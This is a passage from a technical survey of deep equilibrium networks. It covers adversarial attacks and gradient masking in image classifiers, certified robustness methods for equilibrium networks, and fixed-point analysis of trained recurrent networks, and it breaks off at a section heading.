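| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | −11 |
| 100 | 39 | −898 |
| 1,000 | 99.3 | −9,599 |
| Fixed point | 100 | −10,000 |

The matrix formula gives the same final slope, with J = 0.995, (1 − J)⁻¹ = 200 and B = −50. The model becomes more accurate and more sensitive at the same time, even though the update is a contraction for every x.

Liu and colleagues prove more generally that simple contractive updates can represent any function whose slope is limited around each input, even if no single limit holds for all inputs. They accept that imposing a single limit makes a model more robust, but advise against it because it rules out steep functions that some tasks need. This advice is reasonable for computing 1/x or reconstructing an image from partial measurements. It is less convincing for classification under attack, because changing the pixels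 of a typical photograph by up to 8/255 doesn't change the correct label. Any steepness that an attacker exploits within that range therefore comes from the network.

### A gradient that skips the path

Training a DEQ relies on implicit differentiation, which uses the matrix formula instead of going back through the solver's steps. If L is the loss, its gradient with respect to the image is

dL/dx = Bᵀu, where u = Jᵀu + ∂L/∂z

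Replacing B with the derivatives of f with respect to the weights gives the gradient for training. The equation for u is another fixed-point problem, so it needs a second solver. This backward solver uses only the final state z*, so the network can discard the intermediate states.

The result is the exact gradient only if both solvers converge. If the forward solver reaches the fixed point but the backward solver stops after seven plain updates, the backward solver recovers 99% of the sensitivity along a direction with λ = 0.5 but only 7% along one with λ = 0.99. An attacker following that gradient would therefore underestimate the network's sensitivity along the direction in which it is most vulnerable.

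A common alternative is the phantom gradient. To compute it, one applies a few more updates to the solver's final state, each moving the state only part of the way, and backpropagates through those updates. This takes less compute than the second solver but only approximates the true gradient.

### Attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained DEQs

In *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021) combined the attack with the solvers by updating the image, z and u together, rather than solving for z and u again after every change to the image. On MNIST, this took 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 4.4 seconds for PGD.

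They also tested a tiny DEQ on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. PGD lowered its accuracy from 78% to 2%. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 37% but lowered clean accuracy to 55%. In the Los Alamos experiments in Section 4, the same kind of training at the same perturbation length lowered a small feedforward network's clean accuracy by 14 points, compared with 23 for the DEQ. The DEQ's small size and short training of 20 passes through the data may explain part of the difference.

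A larger DEQ, with 10 million parameters, was no more robust. Yang, Pang and Liu (2022) trained it for *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*. It classified 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but ten steps of PGD at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. Yang, Pang and Liu also passed the solver's intermediate states to the last layer, which is possible because these have the same shape as z*. Accuracy under attack was zero from the second state onwards.

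They then trained DEQs adversarially, using either the implicit gradient or the phantom gradient. With the implicit gradient and a budget of eight forward and seven backward solver steps, the network no longer had a usable equilibrium. At every step, f(z; x) and z differed by more than 75% of the size of f(z; x). Penalising large entries in J did not help. The solver needed 18 forward and 20 backward steps to converge again, which slowed training. With the phantom gradient, eight steps reduced the difference to 4%.

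The network that failed to converge appeared robust to PGD because the attack used the wrong gradient. The implicit gradient assumes a fixed point, which this network never reached. With that gradient, accuracy under PGD was 79.97%, slightly higher than the 78.24% on clean images. When PGD used the phantom gradient instead, accuracy fell to 37.07%, and the black-box Square attack reduced it to 5.95%.

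### Attacking the states along the way

Convergence did not remove the problem entirely. In all the adversarially trained DEQs, some intermediate states resisted standard PGD better than the final state did. This suggests stopping the solver early as an easy defence, although the attack had computed its gradient at the final state and nobody had yet attacked the intermediate states directly.

Yang and colleagues built attacks that use gradients estimated at intermediate states. One calculates u alongside z during the forward pass, so that every intermediate state has its own gradient estimate. The other starts from an intermediate state, applies a few updates and backpropagates through them. An attacker can use the gradient for one state or average the gradients for several.

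They tested answers computed from the final state, from one early state, and from the average of all the states. The table shows percentage accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of their PGD attacks.

| Training | State used | Clean | Attack aimed at final state | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit gradient, 50 solver steps | Final | 73.51 | 36.70 | 36.70 |
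| | Early | 86.98 | 73.93 | 12.44 |
| | Average | 75.12 | 39.18 | 39.18 |
| Phantom gradient, 8 solver steps | Final | 78.03 | 42.67 | 42.67 |
| | Early | 79.57 | 51.90 | 29.38 |
| | Average | 79.67 | 49.02 | 47.12 |

The first network's early state seemed to reach 87% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy, a combination that would beat every network now on RobustBench. An attack aimed at the right part of the path to equilibrium reduced robust accuracy to 12%. Averaging the states held up much better, perhaps because a change to the image that produces a wrong answer from one state may not do so from the others.

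### Against feedforward networks of the same size

Yang and colleagues compared the DEQs trained with phantom gradients to two adversarially trained feedforward networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-34-10. The scores are again the lowest under each type of attack, in per cent:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
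| DEQ-Large, average of states | 10 million | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| DEQ-Large, final state | 10 million | 78.03 | 42.67 | 37.27 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| DEQ-XL, average of states | 48 million | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |
| DEQ-XL, final state | 48 million | 82.92 | 48.58 | 43.97 |

They conclude that the DEQs are competitive, and the larger one leads by two points under AutoAttack. But the averaged DEQs lost more accuracy to ten steps of PGD than to AutoAttack, which contains stronger versions of PGD. This is a sign that AutoAttack was not working properly. Yang and colleagues think it fitted its images too closely to approximate gradients. On each network's lower score, the averaged DEQs are slightly behind, at 47.12% against 48.51% and 51.70% against 52.19%.

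The final-state rows are more relevant to whether settling helps. Under AutoAttack, DEQs that answer from the settled state alone are 11 and 8 points less robust than the feedforward networks. They come close only when they also use states that have not settled.

### Stopping early and training the whole path

There is a real reason why an early state could be more robust, apart from the attack having missed it. As in Section 1, the clamped perturbation enters again at every update. If J and B stay roughly constant along the path, it changes the state after t plain updates by

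Δz = (I + J + J² + … + Jᵗ⁻¹) B Δx

Suppose the useful signal lies along a direction with λ = 0.5 and the attack along one with λ = 0.9. After three updates, the signal has grown to 1.75 times its original size, out of an eventual 2, and the attack to 2.71 times, out of an eventual 10. Stopping there keeps 88% of the settled signal but only 27% of the settled attack.

In practice, the benefit of stopping early is unreliable. When the attack targeted the early state, DEQ-Large was less robust if it stopped early than if it settled. For DEQ-XL, early exit scored 48.88% under the strongest PGD attack, barely above the final state's 48.58%.

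A companion paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations Along the Neural Dynamics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), tries to control the whole path. Ordinary adversarial training checks only the final answer, so it puts little direct pressure on the states before it. The paper proposes two changes:

- During training, the loss uses a randomly chosen intermediate state instead of always the final one.
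- At test time, the network repeatedly adjusts the image, within ±8/255 per pixel, to make its own prediction more certain. With the default settings, this happens after every second solver step and takes ten gradient steps each time, or 40 per image.

They tested DEQs of the same size as ResNet-18 with early exit. They unrolled each of the eight states for one to nine steps, with two step sizes, giving 144 versions of PGD, and reported the lowest accuracy. These are their results in per cent for networks trained with TRADES:

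| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.47 | – | 49.14 |
| DEQ | 74.92 | 50.46 | 50.33 |
| DEQ, image adjustment | 73.80 | 51.41 | 50.52 |
| DEQ, random states in training | 77.64 | 51.10 | 49.64 |
| DEQ, both | 78.89 | 55.18 | 51.50 |

With both changes, the DEQ gains 4.7 points under PGD but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. It beats ResNet-18 by 2.4 points, but loses 2.6 on clean images. The effect of combining the changes also depends on the training method. With ordinary PGD training, the two changes together lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.58% to 43.79%.

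The image adjustment deserves some suspicion because earlier papers overstated the robustness of this kind of test-time defence (Section 1). Yang, Li and colleagues transferred attack images between their networks and did not find a substantially stronger attack. They considered it unnecessary to add BPDA, the approximate gradient method from Section 5, to their attacks. An attack designed around the adjustment might still lower the 51.50%.

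The evidence for random-state training is clearer. It reduced the difference between the states for clean and attacked images along the path, but when used alone, it slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack.

The last layer of a DEQ can be applied to every state, so one can track how the prediction changes as the solver runs. This is harder in a ResNet because its layers have different shapes. In one example, the prediction for a clean image became steadily more certain, while the prediction for its attacked copy stayed uncertain and ended up wrong. On average, over three quarters of clean images gave a more certain final prediction than their attacked copies. This difference is too weak to detect attacks reliably, since a detector would not have the clean copy for comparison. Convergence is even less informative, because the solver converged about equally well on clean and attacked images,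 which means a DEQ can converge well and still give the wrong label.

### The feedforward baseline in 2026

Feedforward networks have improved since these comparisons. The table compares the DEQ results with the best RobustBench entries for similar architectures as of April 2026. All figures are robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The DEQ figures are the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack scores.

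| Parameters | Best DEQ above | Feedforward, no extra data | Feedforward, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 million | 51.50 | 52.48 | 58.50 |
| About 48 million | 51.70 | 58.04 | 62.83 |

The DEQs were trained only on CIFAR-10, so the fair comparison is with feedforward networks that also had no extra data. At the smaller size, the feedforward network leads by one percentage point under attack and by seven on clean images (85.71% versus 78.89%). At the larger size, it leads by six points under attack and four on clean images. The 58.50% result used 100 million synthetic images. The top network in the ranking, which is much larger and used 300 million, reaches 73.71%.

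Some of this gap may exist because researchers have spent many years refining training methods for feedforward networks. When Yang, Li and colleagues tried weight decay, which keeps weights small and is standard in adversarial training, the DEQ's training broke down after about 20 passes through the data. Better training methods for DEQs might narrow the gap, but existing results show no robustness advantage for DEQs.

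None of the 99 entries in the ranking is a deep equilibrium model. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only defences that have generally nonzero gradients and that classify images without randomness or an optimisation loop. The image adjustment in the companion paper would certainly count as such a loop, and a DEQ's root solver might.

A recent design could make DEQs easier to test. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) uses a solver whose steps can be reversed exactly. The resulting models outperformed comparable DEQs and feedforward networks on language modelling and image classification, with far fewer evaluations of f than a standard DEQ. Reversibility also gives exact gradients without storing the intermediate states. As Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out, these are gradients of the finite computation rather than of the ideal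 equilibrium. An attacker needs the gradients of the finite computation because it produces the label. PGD on such a model would use gradients of the steps the solver took, which removes the mismatch that made earlier DEQs look robust.

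## Equilibrium networks with proven robustness bounds

Testing equilibrium networks with attacks can overstate their robustness, as Yang and colleagues' experiments in Section 7 showed. A certificate is a proof, so no later attack can overturn it. Some equilibrium networks have weights that make such proofs possible, but those weights also allow only one settled state for each input.

### One equilibrium per input

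Consider a network that settles at

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

where the image x stays clamped and σ acts on each unit separately. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, require that for some positive number m and every vector z,

z · (I − W)z ≥ m‖z‖²

In matrix terms, the symmetric part of I − W must be at least mI. For a single unit with weight w, this means w is at most 1 − m. The unit z ← az + x from Section 1 meets the condition with m = 1 − a. The unit z ← tanh(2z + x), which has three fixed points when x = 0, violates it.

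To see why the condition rules out a second fixed point, take two images that differ by Δx and a settled state for each. The states differ by Δz, and the sums inside σ differ by

Δv = WΔz + UΔx

ReLU and tanh never decrease and never have a slope above 1. Each unit's entry in Δz therefore has the same sign as its entry in Δv, or is zero, and is no larger. Multiplying the entries and adding them up gives

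‖Δz‖² ≤ Δz · Δv = Δz · WΔz + Δz · UΔx

Moving the term with W to the left gives

Δz · (I − W)Δz ≤ Δz · UΔx

The left side is at least m‖Δz‖². The right side is at most ‖Δz‖ ‖U‖ ‖Δx‖, where ‖U‖ is the most by which U can lengthen a vector. Hence

‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) ‖Δx‖

If the two images are identical, Δx is zero, so Δz is zero and the network has at most one settled state per image. The map from image to settled state has ‖U‖/m as a Lipschitz constant. For the unit z ← az + x, this constant equals 1/(1 − a), the exact magnification from Section 1.

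It remains to show that a settled state exists. For ReLU networks one can use the damped update

z ← σ((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b))

which moves only part of the way at each step. If L is the norm of I − W and α is below 2m/L², this update is a contraction, so it converges to exactly one state from any start. Damping matters because the original update may not converge. For example, z ← ReLU(−4z + 1) has a single fixed point at 0.2, but from z = 0 it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. With α = 0.1 it settles at 0.2. The certified state is therefore an attractor of the solver, though not necessarily of the network's own update.

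Designers can build the condition into the weights by writing

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and training A and B freely. The term B − Bᵀ cancels in z · Wz, and AᵀA can only increase z · (I − W)z. The margin m also leaves room for rounding the weights, the subject of *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026). If rounding changes W by a matrix of norm 0.1 and m is 0.5, the rounded network still meets the condition with m = 0.4.

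Winston and Kolter's largest network, with a million parameters, reached 89.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. A neural ODE of the same size reached 59.9% and an augmented version 73.4% before their training broke down. Unconstrained equilibrium networks with the same structure as Winston and Kolter's small ones diverged within a few passes through the training data.

The solver's speed depends on the ratio L/m. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) gives a limit of about 2(L/m)² steps for the damped update to reduce its error by a factor of 2.7. Peaceman–Rachford splitting needs at most about 2L/m steps, but it must invert a matrix that depends on W. At L/m = 10, these limits are 200 and 20 steps. Winston and Kolter found that L grew during training, so their solver needed more and more steps.

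### From a bound to a certificate

Suppose that the class scores are Cz + c, with ‖C‖ = 1, ‖U‖ = 2 and m = 0.5. The scores then move at most 2/0.5 = 4 times as far as the image. The gap between two scores can change by √2 times the distance that the whole score vector moves, because one score can fall while the other rises. If the correct class leads by 1, its lead survives every change to the image shorter than

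1/(4√2) ≈ 0.18

A cruder test, which lets both scores move by the full distance, gives 0.125. Multiplying C by 10 would not help, because it would increase the lead and the bound by the same factor.

A certificate of this kind takes almost no computation once ‖U‖, ‖C‖ and m are known, but the radius it certifies is small. In this example, a full 8/255 perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is almost ten times as long as the radius.

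Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, let the designer choose the limit γ on the magnification from image to scores before training. They also relax Winston and Kolter's condition, which rejects some harmless networks. In Section 7's example, the only connection had a weight of 10 and ran from the second unit to the first. That network has no loop, so it obviously has one settled state, yet the original condition fails once the weight reaches 2. Revay and colleagues give each unit a positive importance λ and require

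2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ

to be positive definite, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of these values. Making the second unit more than 25 times as important as the first satisfies the requirement. A further term in W, computed from U and the output matrix, enforces the chosen limit γ.

They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and attacked them with changes of Euclidean length up to 5:

| Network | Error on clean images | Largest magnification found | Error under attack |
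|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained equilibrium network | 2.1% | 239 | 49% |
| Winston and Kolter's condition | 2.0% | 7.8 | 56% |
| Limit γ = 5 | 1.8% | 2.9 | 46% |
| Limit γ = 1 | 2.4% | 0.87 | 19% |
| Limit γ = 0.2 | 7.4% | 0.18 | 14% |

At the two tightest limits, the search found magnifications of 87% and 92% of γ, so the proven bounds are close to the true values. Training took about 15 seconds per pass through the data, no longer than for an unconstrained network. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, a convolutional network with a limit of 2 misclassified 22.8% of clean images, compared with 19.5% for a monotone network without the limit. The search found a magnification of only 0.8, so that bound was looser.

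The attack column is less trustworthy because the attack took only one gradient step, and the unconstrained network did better under it than the monotone one even though its magnification was 30 times as large. Revay and colleagues do not report how many images their bounds certify.

They also describe the equilibrium as the minimum of a convex energy function, which is true only if ΛW is symmetric. One counterexample has two units with σ(v) = v, a weight of −1 from the second to the first, a weight of +1 from the first to the second, and a constant input of 1 to the first. This network meets their condition with Λ = I and settles at (½, ½), but the two weights cancel in the proposed energy, whose minimum is at (1, 0). Uniqueness doesn't depend on this energy, and their other existence proof uses a contracting differential equation instead. But a network with a guaranteed equilibrium may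 not have the kind of energy function that makes Hopfield networks easy to study.

### Checking each image

A Lipschitz bound covers every image at once, so it must allow for the most sensitive one. Other methods examine the neighbourhood of a single image. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, start from the fact that z = ReLU(v) is equivalent to three polynomial conditions:

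z(z − v) = 0, z ≥ v, z ≥ 0

Applied to every unit, these conditions describe the equilibrium exactly, without reference to the steps that led to it. To certify an image, Chen and colleagues consider how far any wrong class's score could exceed the right class's, over all allowed images and all states that meet the conditions. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they relax it to a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. They certify the image if every wrong class scores below the right one even in the relaxed problem.

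The tests used an MNIST network with 87 hidden units and 100 images. For changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this method certified 99% of the images and took about 1,350 seconds per image on a laptop. A looser variant, which encloses all possible scores in an ellipsoid, certified 92% and took 500 seconds per image. A semidefinite bound on the Lipschitz constant certified 24%. It took 1,500 seconds to compute, but one computation covered all the images. The formula ‖U‖/m certified none.

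The formula does so badly because it measures changes by their Euclidean length. By that measure, its bound on the magnification from image to scores was 4.80, barely above the semidefinite bound of 4.67. Converting it to a per-pixel limit multiplies it by √784 = 28, and a further conversion for the output matrix loosens it again, to about 820. Chen and colleagues computed the semidefinite bound directly for per-pixel changes and got about 110.

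Chen and colleagues certified 99% of images against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.1, but none against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They conclude that these networks resist Euclidean perturbations much better than per-pixel ones. But the per-pixel limit allows much larger perturbations, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.8.

### Intervals that settle

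Interval bound propagation is much cheaper. It keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit and passes the limits through the network. In an equilibrium network the limits depend on each other, so they have to settle too. Take z = ReLU(−0.5z + x) with x between 0.9 and 1.1. The upper limit u and lower limit l must satisfy

u = 1.1 − 0.5l, l = 0.9 − 0.5u

which gives a range from 0.47 to 0.87. The true range is 0.60 to 0.73. The intervals are three times too wide because they treat the z on the right as if it could vary independently of the z on the left.

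With a weight of −4 instead of −0.5, the true range is 0.18 to 0.22, but the interval equations have three solutions. Only the solution from 0 to 1.1 is valid, because the other two have a lower limit above the upper limit. Winston and Kolter's condition still guarantees a unique equilibrium for each x, but it does not guarantee a unique solution to the interval equations. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) gives a parameterisation of the weights under which the interval equations always have exactly one solution.

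*CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) trained equilibrium networks for certification by bound propagation. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, they certified 35.28% of test images. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, they certified 5.55%. Both results were state of the art among networks built from ordinary convolutional and linear layers. *CerDEQ* uses equilibrium networks because feedforward networks need many layers to represent complicated functions, and each extra layer makes certified training harder. An equilibrium layer can replace several of these layers, but its loop can widen intervals just as repeated layers do unless the weights prevent it.

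### Following a set of states

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, developed a verifier called Craft that keeps more information than intervals. It represents a set of states by a zonotope, a many-sided shape that records how errors in different units vary together, plus a separate error range for each unit. Craft works in four steps:

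1. It starts at the clean image's fixed point and applies one solver step to the whole set of allowed images and current states.
2. It repeats this, enlarging the set slightly when needed, until the new set fits inside the previous one.
3. It applies further solver steps to shrink the set.
4. It checks whether every state in the set gives the correct label.

The second step is enough to capture every equilibrium because a solver that starts inside a set that maps into itself stays there, and it always converges to the unique fixed point. The standard analysis of program loops has to cover every state the loop passes through. In a two-unit example, it could not exclude the wrong label, while a set covering only the final states could.

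Müller and colleagues compared Craft with the semialgebraic method on Chen's network of 87 units. The table gives results for the first 100 MNIST images, with average times per correctly classified image:

| Change per pixel | Correct under PGD | Certified, semialgebraic | Time | Certified, Craft | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 1,388 s | 99 | 1.4 s |
| 0.02 | 98 | 92 | 1,187 s | 98 | 2.7 s |
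| 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 600 s | 30 | 15.8 s |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0 | 214 s | 0 | 9.8 s |

Craft certifies at least as many images at every limit and is 22 to 1,000 times faster, though it ran on a graphics processor. At a limit of 0.05, however, 45 images remain undecided because PGD found no successful attack on them and Craft could not prove the network robust. When Müller and colleagues replaced the zonotopes with plain boxes, Craft certified no images at this limit.

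Craft also handled larger networks. It certified 68 of 100 images at 0.05 for a convolutional MNIST network with 648 hidden units, taking 22 seconds each. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with 800 units classified 55 clean images correctly. With changes of up to 2/255, 32 stayed correct under PGD attack and Craft certified 29, taking 41 seconds each. A fully connected network with 200 units classified 63 clean images correctly, but Craft certified only 22, taking 17 seconds each.

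How a network is trained seems to matter more than the verifier's precision. CerDEQ certified a larger share of CIFAR-10 images than Craft did, at four times the perturbation size, and its bounds took little enough compute to use during training. The networks and test images differ, but the gap in perturbation size is large.

Certificates can also cover whole regions of inputs. Müller and colleagues trained a 100-unit equilibrium network to recommend turns that avoid collisions between aircraft. They divided the input space into small pieces and certified the network's recommendation over 82.8% of the relevant region. Most of the gaps lay along the boundaries between recommendations, as expected. Another small gap lay inside a region where the network otherwise always recommended a strong right turn, and inspectors could examine that gap directly.

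### Feedforward networks on the same terms

Exact verification is hard for both kinds of network. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proved that robustness of feedforward ReLU networks to limited per-pixel changes belongs to co-NP, the class of problems whose negative answers have quickly checkable proofs. To prove that a network is not robust, it is enough to list which ReLU units are on and which are off for some misclassified image. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can check whether such an image exists within the limit. Finding the right list is hard, because 87 units have about 10²⁶ possible lists. Wurm's proof does not work for Euclidean limits, because they are not linear constraints.

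The same argument covers a ReLU network with one equilibrium per input. Given a list of active units, z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b) becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities in x and z, and in any solution, z is the network's equilibrium for x. Conversely, Revay and colleagues' networks include ordinary feedforward networks as a special case, so exact verification for the whole class is at least as hard in the worst case as for feedforward networks.

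Approximate methods differ more between the two kinds of network. A verifier for a feedforward network passes bounds through each layer once. A verifier for an equilibrium network must also show that a further update maps its set of states into itself, which requires checking whether one set contains another. For zonotopes, an exact check is intractable in high dimensions, and a known approximate test takes time proportional to about p⁶ for p hidden units. Craft's test takes time proportional to about p³, but it can fail to detect a containment that holds. Tools that propagate linear bounds are among the best for verifying feedforward networks when time is short, but Müller and colleagues found no tractable containment test for those bounds.

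Because the fixed-point equation is compact, the bound ‖U‖/m involves no product over steps, however long the network takes to settle. A simple Lipschitz bound for a feedforward network multiplies the norms of its layers, so ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never magnifies a change in its input that much. Feedforward networks can benefit from the same mathematics. Havens, Araujo and colleagues study the links between Lipschitz constraints for the two types of network in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, and Revay and colleagues' parameterisation can be used to train a feedforward network with a chosen Lipschitz bound.

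Larger networks have been verified among feedforward designs than among equilibrium ones. The largest equilibrium network in Müller and colleagues' robustness tests had 800 hidden units, far fewer than the largest network in the 2026 competition from Section 1, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. The closest to an equal comparison is CerDEQ, which was competitive with feedforward networks tested on the same images with the same perturbation limit.

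Randomised smoothing applies equally to both types because it needs only a classifier's outputs. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation s and the winning label has probability p, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

s Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. At s = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. In practice one estimates p from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It also covers the majority vote, not the original network's answer to a single image.

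Smoothing is less useful for per-pixel limits. A CIFAR-10 certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel must cover changes of Euclidean length 1.74. Even with noise whose standard deviation is half the brightness range, the winning label would need a probability of about 99.975%.

*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) applies this method to equilibrium networks.

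Smoothing takes a lot of compute for such networks because every noisy copy requires its own settling run. A solver can save time by starting each run from the previous copy's fixed point. If a run stops before converging, though, its result depends on the previous copy, which violates the independence assumption in the usual statistical argument.

### What the solver adds to the proof

The certificates of Chen and Müller apply to the exact equilibrium, but a computer returns a state that is only close to it. A complete proof about the computer's answer therefore needs a bound on the solver's error. Borisevich gives one for updates that are contractions. If an update shrinks distances by at least a factor κ, and applying it once more moves the computed state by r, that state lies within

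r/(1 − κ)

of the equilibrium. At κ = 0.99, a movement of 0.001 still allows an error of 0.1. A small movement proves nothing without a bound on κ.

In the worked certificate with a safe radius of 0.18, suppose that the computed state is always within 0.01 of the true one. The measured lead could be wrong by up to 0.014 for the clean image and by the same amount for the altered one. Subtracting both errors reduces the safe radius only from 0.177 to 0.172, but this correction is valid only if one proves the 0.01 bound.

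A proof of convergence is not a proof of robustness, as the 2026 model of Sato and Iiduka illustrates. They limit the factor L by which one update can magnify a change in the hidden state. If the update also magnifies a change in the image by at most K, the settled state moves at most

K/(1 − L)

times as far as the image. Sato and Iiduka's analysis covers L but not K. With L = 0.03 and K = 100, their solver would converge almost at once, and the state could still move 103 times as far as the image.

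In their experiments, a strongly contracting network with L = 0.03 settled in two updates and reached 90.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the standard model needed 18 and reached 93.23%. After one update from zero, the remaining error is at most 3% of the equilibrium's size, so the network is close to a feedforward one. With L = 14.43, far outside the range where convergence is guaranteed, accuracy was 93.73% and the solver still needed slightly fewer steps than for the standard model. Removing only the limit on the convolution weights from a version with L = 1.0 raised accuracy and reduced the number of forward steps. The theory gives a sufficient condition for convergence but does not predict its speed well.

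### One equilibrium or many memories

The condition that makes these proofs possible also prevents a network from storing memories as separate attractors. Take a continuous Hopfield network that stores one pattern ξ of ±1 values:

z = tanh(βWz), with W = ξξᵀ/N

A state z = qξ is a fixed point if q = tanh(βq). For β up to 1, the only solution is q = 0, and the network stores no pattern. Above 1, two more solutions appear, one for the pattern and one for its reverse. Since the largest eigenvalue of W is 1, Winston and Kolter's condition requires β to be at most 1 − m, which is below 1, so the guarantee covers only networks that store no pattern.

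This restriction is acceptable for a classifier because the clamped image determines the equilibrium, and a final layer reads the label from it. It does not work for a memory that receives a cue only as its starting state, because every cue would lead to the same equilibrium. The bounds on corrupted bits in Section 3 apply to starting states, so they allow many attractors, but they do not limit how far a clamped input can move those attractors.

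Borisevich's work also covers networks with several equilibria for the same input. The user supplies a known equilibrium for one input, and the method follows it as the input changes, bounding the error at each step. It can continue through a fold, where two equilibria meet and disappear, by letting the input reverse direction. The method either returns an equilibrium with a certified error or reports that the result is undecided. Borisevich proves that the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of digits requested, if the path is short enough and suitable bounds are available along it. The Lean proof checker has verified the core of the mathematics.

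One of the examples is the tanh unit from Section 1, z ← tanh(2z + x). The path starts at x = 0.50 and z = −0.8, passes through both folds, and ends at x = −0.51 with z between 0.75 and 0.80. Changing the input directly from 0.50 to −0.51 and letting the unit settle from −0.8 would instead bring it to about −0.99. Because the unit has two attractors at x = −0.51, a certificate has to specify which one it covers.

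The method can locate the upper state at x = −0.51 to any number of digits, but that state disappears if the input falls by another 0.023, so no robustness certificate for it could cover a larger change.

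## Reading trained recurrent networks through their fixed points

Fixed points can sometimes explain how a network arrives at its output, even if nobody designed the network to settle. A certificate only bounds how far that output can move.

A recurrent neural network, or RNN, reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same update at every step:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here h is the network's hidden state and xₜ is the current input, such as a word. RNNs were the standard networks for text until transformers replaced them. An RNN's hidden state rarely settles while the network reads, because each new word changes it. But researchers can switch the input off, look for states that the update leaves unchanged, and use them to work out what the network does.

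### Searching for slow states

Running a network until it stops finds only its attractors. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, also wanted the unstable fixed points, which often lie on the borders between basins. They gave each state a number that measures how fast it is moving. For a network that updates in steps, it is

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

They left the weights unchanged and used an optimiser to adjust h until q was as small as possible. Since q is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, the search can find both kinds.

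Minimising q for the tanh unit from Section 1, z ← tanh(2z + x) with x = 0, leads to the unstable fixed point at 0 from any start between about −0.44 and +0.44. The two basins meet at this point.

States where q is small but not zero are also useful. At x = −0.54 the unit's upper attractor has just disappeared, but a state near 0.71 still moves by only 0.004 per update. In a task of ten or twenty steps, such a slow point behaves much like a fixed point.

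Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three inputs sets the matching bit. Starting from 600 states the network had visited, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles, which attract the state from every direction except one. When Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened a pulse meant to flip one bit, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other memory, so the saddle lies on the border between those two memories. The last two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

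### Fast and slow directions

Close to a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear one. With J and B as in Section 7, a small displacement d from the fixed point follows

d ← Jd + Bx

The eigenvalues of J determine whether the fixed point is stable (Section 7) and how long the network's memory lasts. A displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks to 37% of its size in 1/|ln|λ|| steps, or about 1.4 steps for λ = 0.5 and 100 steps for λ = 0.99.

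Here is a two-unit network with those two eigenvalues:

d₁ ← 0.99d₁ + 0.49d₂

d₂ ← 0.5d₂

The sum d₁ + d₂ shrinks by only 1% per step, while everything else fades quickly. The table shows what remains of two different pushes.

| Push from one word | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 175 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.49, 0.50) | (0.90, 0.00) | (0.17, 0.00) |
| (1, −1) | (0.50, −0.50) | (0.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.00) |

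The second push is larger, but its two parts add up to zero, so its effect fades. The first push moves from the second unit to the first unit and stays there for a long time. Someone who watched only the units' immediate response to each word would wrongly expect the second push to last longer.

If the slow eigenvalue were exactly 1, the sum would never fade, and every state with d₂ = 0 would be a fixed point. These fixed points would form a line attractor, which can store a number as a position along the line. Separate attractors can store the number only by rounding it.

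### Adding up praise and complaints

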